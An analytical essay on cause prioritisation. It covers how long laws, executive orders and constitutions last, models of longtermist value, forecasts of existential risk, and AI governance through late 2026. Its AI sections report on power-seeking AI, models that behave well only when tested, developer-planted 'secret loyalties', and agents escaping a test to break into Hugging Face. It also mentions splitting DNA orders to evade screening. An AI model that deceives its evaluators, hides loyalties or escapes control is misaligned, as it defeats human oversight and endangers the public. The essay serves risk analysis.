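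*The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) provides independent evidence. It applies the same design to 1,640 local referendums on funding land conservation, held in 1,031 American municipalities between 1988 and 2012. Places that narrowly lost a first vote went on to hold about 0.5 more referendums than places that narrowly won, and to pass about 0.28 more. The losers started one successful referendum behind, so they made up a little over a quarter of the difference during the study period. Gill and colleagues stress that advocates often reverse a defeat, but their figures also imply that most of the initial difference remained. The study covers one kind of spending over at most 24 years, so it can't confirm effects that last a century.

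The findings suggest that AI rules will persist less than the average state law, because AI attracts a lot of attention and legislators can easily adjust a rule's thresholds, exemptions and penalties. A testing requirement that fails this year may return next year with a narrower scope. In that case, the benefit of winning the first vote would have been a stronger requirement a year earlier. Obscure provisions seem more likely to persist. An agency's legal mandate, or the definition of a regulated model, could stay in force for decades because few people outside the field care enough to reopen it. For the same reason, a badly drafted definition could do harm for decades.

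### Executive orders, treaties and constitutions

In *Executive action that lasts*, Lowande and Poznansky (2024) analysed American executive orders issued between 1937 and 2021 and found that about 75 per cent had never been revoked, even though a president can cancel a predecessor's order with a signature. Orders with immediate consequences for the use, release or movement of government property and staff were about 9 percentage points less likely than others to be revoked. A change of party in the White House tended to lead to revocation mainly when an order's effects were continuing and reversible.

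Cancelling a president's order doesn't always undo what it did. A later president cannot make published secrets secret again or put extracted oil back in the ground. But the ban on American aid to foreign organisations that provide abortions is easy to impose and lift, and presidents from Reagan to Biden did so as power changed hands. An order that requires AI companies to keep sending reports to an agency is similarly easy to reverse, while one that publishes test data, or gives a testing institute its own building and computers, leaves something in place after it is cancelled.

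The 75 per cent figure may overstate how durable recent orders are, because later presidents have had less time to revoke them. It also predates January and February 2025, when President Trump revoked 91 of President Biden's executive orders, 67 of them through a single order, as Lawfare's *Understanding Executive Orders 14148 and 14236* reports. Trump also ended a policy on federal contractors that Lyndon Johnson had established in 1965, so even a policy that has lasted sixty years can be revoked. The estimate for an order on a subject that divides the parties should therefore be much shorter than the historical average suggests. Survival also doesn't measure contingency, since the next president might have issued the same order anyway.

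Lowande and Poznansky's review of earlier research notes that legal scholars have long argued that treaties outlast agreements that Congress approves by ordinary majorities. Informal agreements between governments are more flexible, but also easier to abandon. Even formal treaties can end, as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited American and Soviet missile defences from 1972, did when the United States withdrew in 2002. A treaty's age is a poor measure of its effect, because states are most willing to sign when they already intend to do what it requires. An AI treaty would probably outlast a pledge between two leaders, but part of that difference would reflect the consensus among states that made the treaty possible.

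National constitutions are less durable than their purpose suggests. *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, by Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, found that only half last more than nineteen years. Lifespans vary widely by region. According to Brian Christopher Jones's *Post-WWII Constitutional Downturn?* (2025), the 95 constitutions of Western Europe, the United States and Canada have lasted 43 years on average, and the 289 of Latin America and the Caribbean only 15. Norway has kept the same constitution since 1814, while the Dominican Republic has had 33. The regional averages include constitutions still in force, whose final lifespans will be longer.

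Someone designing an institution should therefore start from the record of the country concerned and consider the period as well. France's 13 constitutions before 1945 averaged about 12 years, but its two since then have averaged almost 40. Individual provisions can also last longer or shorter than the constitution itself, because drafters often copy them from the old text into the new one, and legislators can amend a clause while the constitution survives. Jones counted only replacements, so the figures don't show how long a particular protection, such as an independent court, would last.

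### When later events cancel the effect

Even a law that lasts a century covers a tiny part of the far future. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney asks whether people today can predictably make a difference that lasts far longer. In Tarsney's model, an action raises the probability that the world is in some better state 1,000 years from now. After that date, chance events can cancel the difference. If the better state is the survival of civilisation, the difference ends if a later catastrophe destroys civilisation, or if another intelligent species would by then have filled the gap left by human extinction. Similarly, an institutional reform stops making a difference if it is later repealed, or if someone else would have adopted it by then anyway.

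Let r be the rate at which these nullifying events occur each year. The chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt). If the better state is worth v more per year than the alternative, and humanity stays on Earth, the expected value of the action is

EV = pv ∫ e^(−rt) dt

The integral runs from the 1,000-year mark to when Earth becomes uninhabitable, which Tarsney puts at 500 million years. Unless r is extremely small, the integral is close to 1/r, the average wait for the first nullifying event, so if such events are ten times rarer, the action is about ten times as valuable.

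Tarsney uses the model to compare two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would buy about 10,000 years of healthy life. For the other option, reducing the risk of extinction, Tarsney deliberately chooses pessimistic numbers. He assumes that if humanity devoted all its labour to survival for a thousand years, its chance of surviving would rise by only one percentage point, so $1 million raises it by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He also assumes that civilisation produces 6 billion years of healthy life annually. On these assumptions, reducing extinction risk is better only if nullifying events happen less than about once every 80 million years.

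That threshold is very sensitive to the inputs. If $1 million buys a one-in-ten-billion improvement in the chance of survival, and future civilisation produces a hundred times as much value each year, the threshold would be one event every 170 years. Tarsney also considers a future in which humanity settles other stars, so the value at stake grows roughly with the cube of time. In that case, the threshold is about one event every 7,400 years, even with the original pessimistic estimate of p.

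Nobody knows the true value of r, and Tarsney finds that this uncertainty favours the longtermist option. If there is even a small chance that civilisation becomes very stable and spreads through space, the enormous value of that outcome accounts for most of the expected value. Giving modest weight to several favourable assumptions at once makes reducing extinction risk over 100 billion times as valuable as the health programmes. But nearly all of this advantage comes from very unlikely outcomes. Tarsney considers the longtermist case sound for someone willing to maximise expected value even when it depends on such small probabilities, but open to doubt for anyone else.

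The most useful result for choosing between policy areas is Tarsney's suggestion that r is probably much higher for institutional reforms than for preventing extinction, because later generations can undo a reform, or make it themselves if the present generation does not. Freitas-Groff's results give an idea of how much higher. The effect of passing a state policy has a half-life of about 50 years, which corresponds to an r of about 0.014 per year. At that constant rate, only about a millionth of the effect would remain after 1,000 years. This estimate is too pessimistic, because the effect fades more slowly after the first few decades, but a reform would still need some special reason to last for millennia.

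A law can have a permanent effect even if it is later repealed. If a laboratory safety rule prevents an extinction during its 30 years in force, that effect lasts as long as humanity does. For policies meant to prevent catastrophe, the analyst should therefore estimate how many extra years of protection they provide during the dangerous period. If a law lowers existential risk by 0.0001 percentage points each year it is in force, 40 extra years during that period lower the risk by 0.004 points. If the danger passes after 10 years, the law can lower the risk by at most 0.001 points. For policies meant to improve the society that survives, the improvement itself has to last, so the lifespans of laws and constitutions are directly relevant to the estimate.

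Some improvements may last far longer than others, but reformers may be unable to tell which. Tarsney thinks this ignorance is a bigger obstacle than lack of power. For example, a constitution might become almost unchangeable once certain habits form around it, and a person who knew which clauses would matter could influence them before then. Today, reformers rarely know enough about how societies change to make such precise choices.

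### Two opposite effects of advanced AI

The historical record reflects the speed at which technology and political power changed in the past. Advanced AI could make a policy's useful life much shorter or very much longer than that record suggests.

A rule can stay in force after it has stopped doing any good. Freitas-Groff suggests that policies are now so politically durable that technology may limit their effects more than repeal does. For instance, a law might require safety tests for any AI model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less, the law will no longer cover them. An estimate of how long the law lasts should then count only the few years in which it affects what developers do. An agency that can revise the threshold could stay useful for longer, though a future government could also use that power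 to weaken the rule.

The argument that AI could make an arrangement permanent starts from the reasons arrangements end. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) found that wars and other crises destabilise constitutions, and that ambitious leaders threaten them. Leaders also die, and their successors may want something else.

Advanced AI could weaken each of these causes. A government could entrust its founding rules to AI systems that do not age, and keep many copies that check one another for changes. The permanently loyal AI supporters that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes could protect a constitution against a coup, or protect a dictator who had used AI to take power. Rival states would remain a threat unless one became dominant or all accepted a binding agreement that AI systems enforced. If all these protections were in place,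 r for such a regime could fall close to zero.

The argument for lock-in depends on every step holding. AI systems might fail to preserve the aims their makers intended, and a regime with perfectly loyal forces could still lose a war. AI could also cause more shocks by producing new weapons or shifting wealth quickly between countries. Historical evidence cannot settle whether lock-in would happen, because no past government had such tools. The argument justifies giving lock-in some probability, but it provides no way to calculate that probability.

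A single estimate of how long a policy change lasts hides the large difference between the two possibilities. The example below uses invented probabilities for an AI safety rule. In each case, failing to adopt the rule now halves the expected number of useful years. In the lock-in case, this means there is an even chance that someone else would adopt the rule before the arrangement became permanent.

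| What happens to the rule | Probability | Useful years if it passes now | Useful years if it fails now | Contribution to expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology makes it obsolete | 70% | 10 | 5 | 3.5 years |
| It lasts like an ordinary law | 29% | 80 | 40 | 11.6 years |
| It becomes part of a locked-in order | 1% | 10,000 | 5,000 | 50 years |

The expected gain is about 65 years, and more than three-quarters of it comes from lock-in, the least likely case. If the probability of lock-in were 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, and the probability of the ordinary case rose by the same amount, the gain would fall to about 20 years. Reporting the cases separately lets a reader who doubts the lock-in argument see the gain without that case.

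The table also gives every year equal value, but some years probably matter more than others. The ten years before a rule becomes obsolete could include the most dangerous period in AI development, and a rule that worked then would have a permanent effect if it prevented extinction. Lock-in could also preserve a mistake for 10,000 years as easily as a good rule. Someone unsure whether a rule is right therefore has a reason to include a review date or a workable amendment procedure, even though this makes the rule less likely to last.

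## Estimating the chance of catastrophe in each area

A rule that halves the chance of a catastrophe does a hundred times as much good when that chance is 10 per cent as when it is 0.1 per cent, and published estimates for AI alone differ by more than a factor of a hundred. Estimates come from historical frequencies, models that split a catastrophe into steps, surveys of experts, and forecasting tournaments that reward accuracy.

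### Base rates and models

A base rate is how often something has happened before. Base rates work well for asteroid impacts, which have left a long geological record, and badly for nuclear war. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* describes how participants in a 2022 tournament struggled to set a base rate for nuclear catastrophe. Most said it was zero, because the bombs dropped on Japan killed far too few people to qualify. Others counted hostile uses of nuclear weapons and got one or two in 77 years. One team noted that the choice of base rate could change the final estimate tenfold or more.

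A count of zero is also weak evidence about the future. Some forecasters used the rule of three, which states with 95 per cent confidence that an event that has not happened in n years has an annual chance below 3/n. For 77 years the limit is 3.9 per cent a year, and a risk that high would make catastrophe almost certain by 2100. Other forecasters listed near misses, such as the Cuban missile crisis, and estimated the chance that each could have ended in war. This method uses more evidence, but forecasters have to judge which incidents to include and how close each came to war, and governments may still be keeping some incidents secret.

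Dangers with no history at all need a model. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the chance that by 2070 AI systems will seek power in ways nobody intended and do more than $1 trillion of damage. The institute's companion post on AI risk lists the steps, each of which assumes the ones before it:

- It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems capable of this: 65 per cent.
- People have strong incentives to build and deploy them: 80 per cent.
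- Systems that would not seek power are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use: 40 per cent.
- Some deployed systems do seek power, with damage on that scale: 65 per cent.

Multiplying the four steps gives about 14 per cent, and Carlsmith estimates a 5 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe by the same date. Adding ten percentage points to each step would raise the product to 25 per cent, so modest disagreements about each step can make a large difference to the total. A model like this lets two people with different totals find the step they disagree about, but it covers only one route to disaster. Carlsmith's steps leave out, for example, a person who uses obedient AI to seize power.

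### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament, known as the XPT, ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 experts, along with 89 superforecasters, who had a record of accurate forecasts over periods of up to about two years. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that participants first made forecasts alone and then joined a team made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. The organisers later merged each superforecaster team with a team of experts, and everyone debated again before submitting new forecasts. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, and the organisers paid prizes for persuasive written arguments.

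The tournament defines a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10 per cent of the world's population within five years. *The Extinction Tournament*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that the Black Death and Genghis Khan's armies each killed about 20 per cent of humanity, but over decades, so perhaps nothing in recorded history would qualify. The tournament counts any fall in the world's population to below 5,000 as extinction.

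The table gives median forecasts for 2100, partly from the institute's announcement of *Forecasting Existential Risks*, its main paper on the tournament. In the AI and nuclear rows, the experts are specialists in that field. The last column gives Ord's estimates from *The Precipice* (2020), which cover the following hundred years and all existential catastrophes, including those that leave survivors.

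| | Superforecasters | Experts | Ord (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, any cause | 9% | 20% | – |
| Extinction, any cause | 1% | 6% | 17% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% | – |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% | 10% |
| Catastrophe from nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | – |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% | 0.1% |

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, while the specialists thought AI was the more likely cause. Both groups thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. A nuclear war is less likely to cause extinction because it would probably leave survivors in remote places and in much of the Southern Hemisphere. Dividing the superforecasters' median estimate for extinction by their median for catastrophe gives a rough chance that a catastrophe would lead to extinction,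 which is about one in six for AI and one in 54 for nuclear weapons.

Ord puts the risk from AI at a hundred times the risk from nuclear war, so a ranking based on his estimates favours AI governance far more than one based on the tournament's. The difference is partly one of definition, because Ord's estimate for AI also covers outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control. Ord and the superforecasters differ even more on engineered pathogens, which he puts at 3.3 per cent and they put at 0.01 per cent.

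Participants who gave a high figure for one danger tended to give high figures for the others. Analysts who compare two dangers should therefore take both estimates from the same group. Dividing the specialists' 3 per cent for AI by the superforecasters' 0.074 per cent for nuclear weapons would give a ratio of about 40, which neither group believes.

The institute's tables have no row for human-caused climate change. The independent question about total risk should include it, but an analyst who wants a separate figure has to start from physical estimates of extreme warming.

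Few participants changed their minds over months of argument. In a follow-up project, the institute brought together 22 people from opposite ends of the debate about AI. The worried side put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. Neither side changed its estimate much in that project either.

The experts' higher estimates are hard to interpret for several reasons. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement that has long worried about extinction, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. About half the experts also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and those who stayed may have been unusually concerned. There were only 13 nuclear specialists, though a larger survey in 2024 helps make up for this.

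The superforecasters' estimates also have problems. The institute couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so for dates after 2030 it rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. The top 20 per cent of superforecasters at this task put the chance of extinction from AI at only 0.088 per cent. But superforecasters beat experts at the task mainly by predicting the answers of other superforecasters, a small group who often discuss such questions with one another.

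Estimates also depend on how the question is worded. In a parallel survey of the public, asking for odds, such as one in a million, instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by six orders of magnitude. An institute employee expected a smaller effect on tournament participants, who had thought about the subject more, but the institute had not tested this. Any median below 1 per cent could therefore be wrong by a large factor.

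### How the short-run forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarises the results, which the institute published that September. Superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent. Across this and three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent and experts 24.6 per cent.

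Forecasters made the opposite error with climate technology, where they overestimated progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 320,000 tonnes from superforecasters and 600,000 from experts.

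The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but the typical participant did no better than a formula that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, which is a reason to prefer a group's median to any one person's estimate, including Ord's.

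The institute found no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their long-run forecasts. The most accurate quarter of participants held much the same range of views about extinction as the least accurate. Short-run accuracy therefore did not show whose long-run forecasts to trust, which the institute had hoped it would.

The errors about AI still matter for the long-run forecasts, because some participants doubted that very capable AI would arrive in time to do much harm. After the tournament, the institute asked for forecasts that assumed AI able to fully replace human labour would arrive by 2070. Superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and experts' from 2 to 6 per cent. The new question covered extinction from any cause, so the increase for AI alone is probably a little smaller. Someone who now thinks such AI very likely by 2070 should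 move most of the way to the higher figures. But the superforecasters' figure is still a sixth of the experts', so faster progress does not settle the dispute. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether advanced AI would have the motive and the means to kill nearly everyone.

### Newer surveys of AI risk

In a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research group, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The mean is higher because a minority of researchers gave very large numbers. An analyst who uses the mean will score AI governance about three times as high as one who uses the median, so analysts should say which they used. The same paper reports that the audience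 at a Harvard debate on the subject gave a mean of about 50 per cent in answer to a similar question, so people who attend such events are evidently not typical of AI researchers.

Estimates of the chance of catastrophe depend heavily on the threshold used to define it, as two expert panels from 2026 show. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in three rounds, letting them see one another's reasons between rounds. The experts gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if governments and companies added no new safeguards. For dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design, they put the chance at 21.5 per cent. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and a severe enough cyberattack might cause losses that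 large. The categories also overlap, so adding their probabilities would count some disasters twice.

The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 that, like the tournament, defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10 per cent of humanity, or over 800 million people. The median expert put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08 per cent if AI progresses slowly and 1 per cent if it progresses rapidly. The figures for 2100 were 2 and 10 per cent. Rapid progress meant that AI would match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. Even assuming rapid progress, the experts were slightly less worried than the tournament's AI specialists had been in 2022, although the two panels had different members.

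Two other recent studies are less useful for estimating the probability. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 4,000 researchers and found that only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main worry. But someone who thinks extinction is 5 per cent likely can still worry more about something nearer. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question. The median answer was 10 per cent, and the answers varied far less than those of human experts. But the models are trained on much the same text, so their agreement is weak evidence about the risk.

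*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that many AI experts knew little about the central ideas of AI safety, which partly explains why estimates range from near zero to 99 per cent. This is also a reason not to assume that people who are skilled at building AI are skilled at predicting its dangers. However, people who have studied safety arguments closely may have done so because they were already worried.

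Estimates from forecasting websites fall between those of the camps. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that in March 2026 the average forecast on Metaculus was a 5 per cent chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points. For comparing policy areas, a reasonable range for existential catastrophe from AI this century is 0.4 to 10 per cent. This range runs from the superforecasters' median to Ord's estimate and includes AI researchers' median estimate. The corresponding range for nuclear weapons is about 0.07 to 0.6 per cent.

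### Areas that act mainly as risk factors

To score work on a risk factor, such as polarisation or climate change, an analyst estimates how much the work changes the factor, and multiplies this by the factor's effect on each catastrophe:

reduction in risk = change in the factor's probability × sum of (risk with the factor − risk without it)

Suppose the factor is a severe confrontation between great powers in the next 30 years. The figures below are invented.

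| Existential catastrophe from | Chance with a confrontation | Chance without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 0.3% | 0.05% | 0.25 points |
| AI | 6% | 4% | 2 points |
| Engineered pandemic | 1.2% | 1% | 0.2 points |
| Total | | | 2.45 points |

If 1,000 years of diplomatic work lowered the chance of a confrontation from 20 to 19.9 per cent, existential risk would fall by 0.1 per cent of 2.45 points, or 0.00245 points. That is close to the 0.00275 points in the earlier example of an area that tackles a catastrophe directly. More than four-fifths of the benefit comes through AI, so an analyst who considered only nuclear war would miss most of it.

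Each additional link in the chain reduces the effect. If a climate measure cut the chance of a world food crisis by 1 percentage point, and such a crisis made a confrontation 5 percentage points more likely, the chance of a confrontation would fall by 0.05 percentage points and existential risk by about 0.0012 percentage points.

The differences in the last column have to be causal effects, but forecasts often show only correlations. The institute's 2026 panel estimated that an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 8 percentage points more likely with rapid progress than with slow progress. If speed caused that whole difference, a law that shifted one percentage point of probability from rapid to slow progress would cut the risk by 0.08 points. The forecasters said that speed itself is dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. But progress might also be rapid because powerful AI is easy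 to build, and a law that slowed the largest companies would leave that danger in place.

Risk factors also make it easy to count one reduction twice. The 2 points in the AI row could appear under diplomacy, because diplomats eased the tension, and again under AI governance, because the danger comes from AI. The institute's panel gave a 25 per cent chance that at least two of eight large democracies will have become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progresses rapidly. Preventing this could likewise be counted under both AI governance and democracy promotion. An analyst can avoid double counting by crediting each reduction only to the area whose workers would bring it about.

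Even separate measures can have overlapping benefits. Suppose a treaty and a testing law would each halve a 4 per cent risk. Either one alone would cut the risk by 2 percentage points, but both together would cut it to 1 per cent, a reduction of 3 points rather than 4. This matters little for deciding where one more person should work, but a funder who pays for both measures would overstate their benefit by adding the two scores.

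### Whether high risk weakens the case for reducing it

It seems natural that the more danger humanity is in, the more valuable it is to reduce the danger. The philosopher David Thorstad disputes this. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, extends a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski in which humanity faces the same risk, r, in every century. If each century that humanity survives is worth v, then getting through the present one is worth

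v + (1 − r)v + (1 − r)²v + … = v/r

With a risk of 20 per cent a century this comes to five centuries' worth of value, because another catastrophe is likely to follow before long. With a risk of 2 per cent it comes to 50. Now suppose that some policy removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later centuries alone. The chance of survival rises by fr, and the gain is

fr × v/r = fv

Removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth a tenth of a century whether the risk is 20 per cent or 2 per cent, and removing all of it is worth only one century. If the policy instead removes a fixed number of percentage points, it is worth less when the risk is higher. A cut of 0.1 percentage points is worth 0.05 centuries when the risk is 2 per cent, but 0.005 centuries when it is 20 per cent.

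The usual reply is that the present is a time of perils, an unusually dangerous period that will end if humanity survives it. According to the EA Forum's *Time of perils*, Carl Shulman expects existential risk to approach zero within a few centuries, partly because wealth and technology will protect people against natural disasters. According to a summary of Thorstad's *High risk, low reward*, the reply restores an overwhelming case for reducing risk only if the dangerous period lasts less than 50 centuries, risk then falls below 1 per cent a century, and each century is more valuable than the last. The calculations below leave out that growth in value and start from a 20 per cent risk this century.

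| Risk in later centuries | Value of surviving this century | Value of cutting this century's risk by 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|
| 20% for ever | 5 centuries | 0.005 centuries |
| 1% from the next century | 100 centuries | 0.1 centuries |
| 20% for nine more centuries, then 0.1% | 139 centuries | 0.14 centuries |
| 0.1% from the next century | 1,000 centuries | 1 century |

The same cut in risk is worth 200 times as much in the last row as in the first. Thorstad is not convinced by the arguments for a time of perils, which require strong assumptions. New technology created most of the present danger, so anyone making them has to explain why later technology will protect people more than it threatens them. Similarly, an online discussion of Thorstad's paper argues that an economic growth model predicts falling risk only by assuming that safety research lowers risk exponentially and fast enough.

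Someone who doubts the reply can still give it some weight. If the last row has a 10 per cent chance of being right and the first row has a 90 per cent chance, the expected value is about 0.1 centuries, roughly 20 times the figure in the first row. As in Tarsney's model, most of that value comes from the less likely case.

Thorstad's objection lowers the estimated value of all work that prevents extinction in the same century by the same factor, so it does not change how AI governance and nuclear policy rank against each other. It does matter when comparing either of them with work whose benefits come sooner. A reform that made the present century 1 per cent better would be worth just under 0.01 centuries. That is more than the value of cutting risk by 0.1 points if risk stays at 20 per cent for ever, but less than a hundredth of the value of that cut if risk falls to 0.1 per cent after this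 century.

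## Appraising AI governance

Most published estimates put the chance of an existential catastrophe higher for AI than for anything else in this comparison. This higher risk is a reason to work on AI policy only if policy can reduce it. To do that, a rule has to change what companies or governments do, and the change has to help prevent a catastrophe.

### Four routes to a lasting effect

The most discussed danger is that developers lose control, possibly permanently, of systems that pursue aims nobody intended. In *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, Qureshi (2026) argues that losing control becomes more dangerous as AI takes over important jobs in the economy, because the systems then have more resources to use against people.

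The main policy tools are testing and disclosure. Developers check their models for dangerous abilities, publish their safety plans and report accidents. Testing is the step most likely to fail, because a model may behave well when examined and badly in use. Tests before release can also come too late. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a controlled internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). After recent failures of this kind, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, called for mandatory incident reports and more visibility into how companies use models internally.

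People can misuse an AI that does exactly what they ask. The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic announced it had stopped a series of attempts to develop biological weapons with its models. Liability law gives developers a financial reason to watch for such users, but it works worst for the largest disasters, since no company could pay for millions of deaths. Dean Ball, a co-author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and a prominent sceptic of early regulation, accepts that markets, insurance and liability may deal poorly with very unlikely catastrophes.

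In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Ball recommends several imperfect defences against biological attack. AI companies would monitor use, firms that make DNA to order would screen customers and sequences, and governments would watch for outbreaks and prepare to make vaccines quickly. If firms screen only sequences longer than 50 units, for example, a buyer can order pieces of 49 and join them. Four independent defences that each stopped half of all attempts would together stop about 94 per cent, but these defences are not fully independent, because a skilled attacker who gets past one is more likely to get past the next.

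A small group could also use AI to take power and keep it. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* describes "secret loyalties", where a system appears to serve the public but its developers have trained it to advance their own interests. Armies and ministries that adopted the system could hand control to those developers without noticing. Independent audits of the models governments use would help, as would courts and legislatures that can overrule whoever controls those models. Enforcement is the weak point, because the government responsible for it may be the one seizing power. 80,000 Hours is unsure how likely such power grabs are. It thinks they might deserve more attention than AI takeover because so few people work on them, but also that they might add little danger if others solved the other AI problems.

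The last route is a race between states, in which each neglects safety for fear of falling behind. Policymakers can withhold advanced chips from a rival or negotiate limits with it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. Several of them compare chips to uranium, since both are physical inputs that governments can track. Governments can impose export controls without the rival's consent, but the controls need competent enforcement. Watney, in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, mentions a loophole in American chip controls that lasted for months.

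International agreements can fail because a rival refuses to join. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put all dangerous nuclear activity under an international body, but the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. According to one of the works in Hatz's review, rivals will likewise reject AI proposals that lock in one country's lead. Export controls are meant to preserve a lead, so they may make an agreement harder to reach.

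A law also has to work at every step. Suppose, with invented figures, that a testing law covers 80 per cent of dangerous systems, tests detect half of those, and regulators stop half of what the tests detect. The law then removes 20 per cent of the risk. Extending the law to every dangerous system would raise that figure to 25 per cent, while improving detection from 50 to 80 per cent would raise it to 32 per cent. In this case, someone who designs better tests contributes more than someone who closes gaps in the law's coverage.

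### What governments had done by December 2026

American federal policy on AI has been unstable. In The Contrarian's *Memo to Democrats*, a former member of President Biden's technology staff recalls that the second Trump administration quickly dismantled the team's work, and thinks that work lacked a real public mandate. Meanwhile, states passed their own laws, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require leading developers to publish safety protocols and disclose breaches. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they considered onerous. Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026) explains that the order did not itself cancel any state laws.

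Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). It set up a voluntary framework under which companies give the government access to powerful models before release. According to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*, access lasts up to 30 days, down from 90 in earlier drafts that the industry had opposed, and the order rules out any licensing requirement.

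Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, over security fears, and the public lost access to them until 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and received approval for a general release in early July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that a framework with such consequences is voluntary in name only. The centre is left-leaning, but the Foundation for American Innovation, which usually favours lighter regulation, agrees. Its *What Should Be Done* (2026) adds that nobody, including the administration, seemed to know what a company had to do to win approval. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) points out that the framework was still unpublished in October.

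The events of June 2026 are good evidence that a government can stop the release of a leading model within days, but much weaker evidence that doing so makes anybody safer. An assessor has to establish separately that a government adopted a rule, that companies obeyed it, that their systems became safer, and that the chance of catastrophe fell. The American record supports the first two. On the third, nobody has shown that the withdrawal prevented an attack. OpenAI's agents escaped a few weeks later, and a rule about release does not cover a model that its developer is still testing.

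Other commitments have even less of a record. On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised at the White House to regulate themselves through internal controls, board oversight and outside audits. Infobae reports that Trump called the pact morally binding, but courts can't enforce a moral obligation. The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against makers of general-purpose models since August 2026. Its powers come from legislation, so they should outlast a change of leadership better than an American order would. However, four months is too short to judge their effect on safety.

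The Democrats' victory in the November midterms makes new American rules more likely but not certain. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) predicts hearings on safety incidents from early 2027. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate's commerce committee, wants enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. Representative Lori Trahan has drafted a bill that would make developers liable when their systems do things that would be unlawful for a person. But Trump can veto bills until January 2029, most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Democrats disagree about licensing and liability. Measures with support in both parties have the best odds, such as children's online safety and chip export controls, though only the chip controls bear directly on existential risk.

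States will probably keep setting the strictest American rules, since the new Congress is unlikely to override them. Walters (2026) reports in *AI fears, profits play yin-yang roles in CA* that Governor Gavin Newsom is willing to call a special session of California's legislature on AI. Walters also notes that the state's budget depends on taxes from people the AI boom has made rich, which gives its politicians a reason not to press the industry too hard.

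### People and money

Qureshi cites a 2025 count of 1,100 people at organisations that work on existential risk from AI. About 600 of them did technical research, such as studying how models reason, and about 500 worked on governance, policy or advocacy. A similar estimate for 2022 put the second group at only 100. The 2025 count leaves out academics and officials who don't describe their work as AI safety, and probably overstates the numbers at some research centres with broader interests. Qureshi thinks a few thousand people in all focus on the most important AI risks. By comparison, the Nature Conservancy, an environmental charity, employs 3,000 to 4,000.

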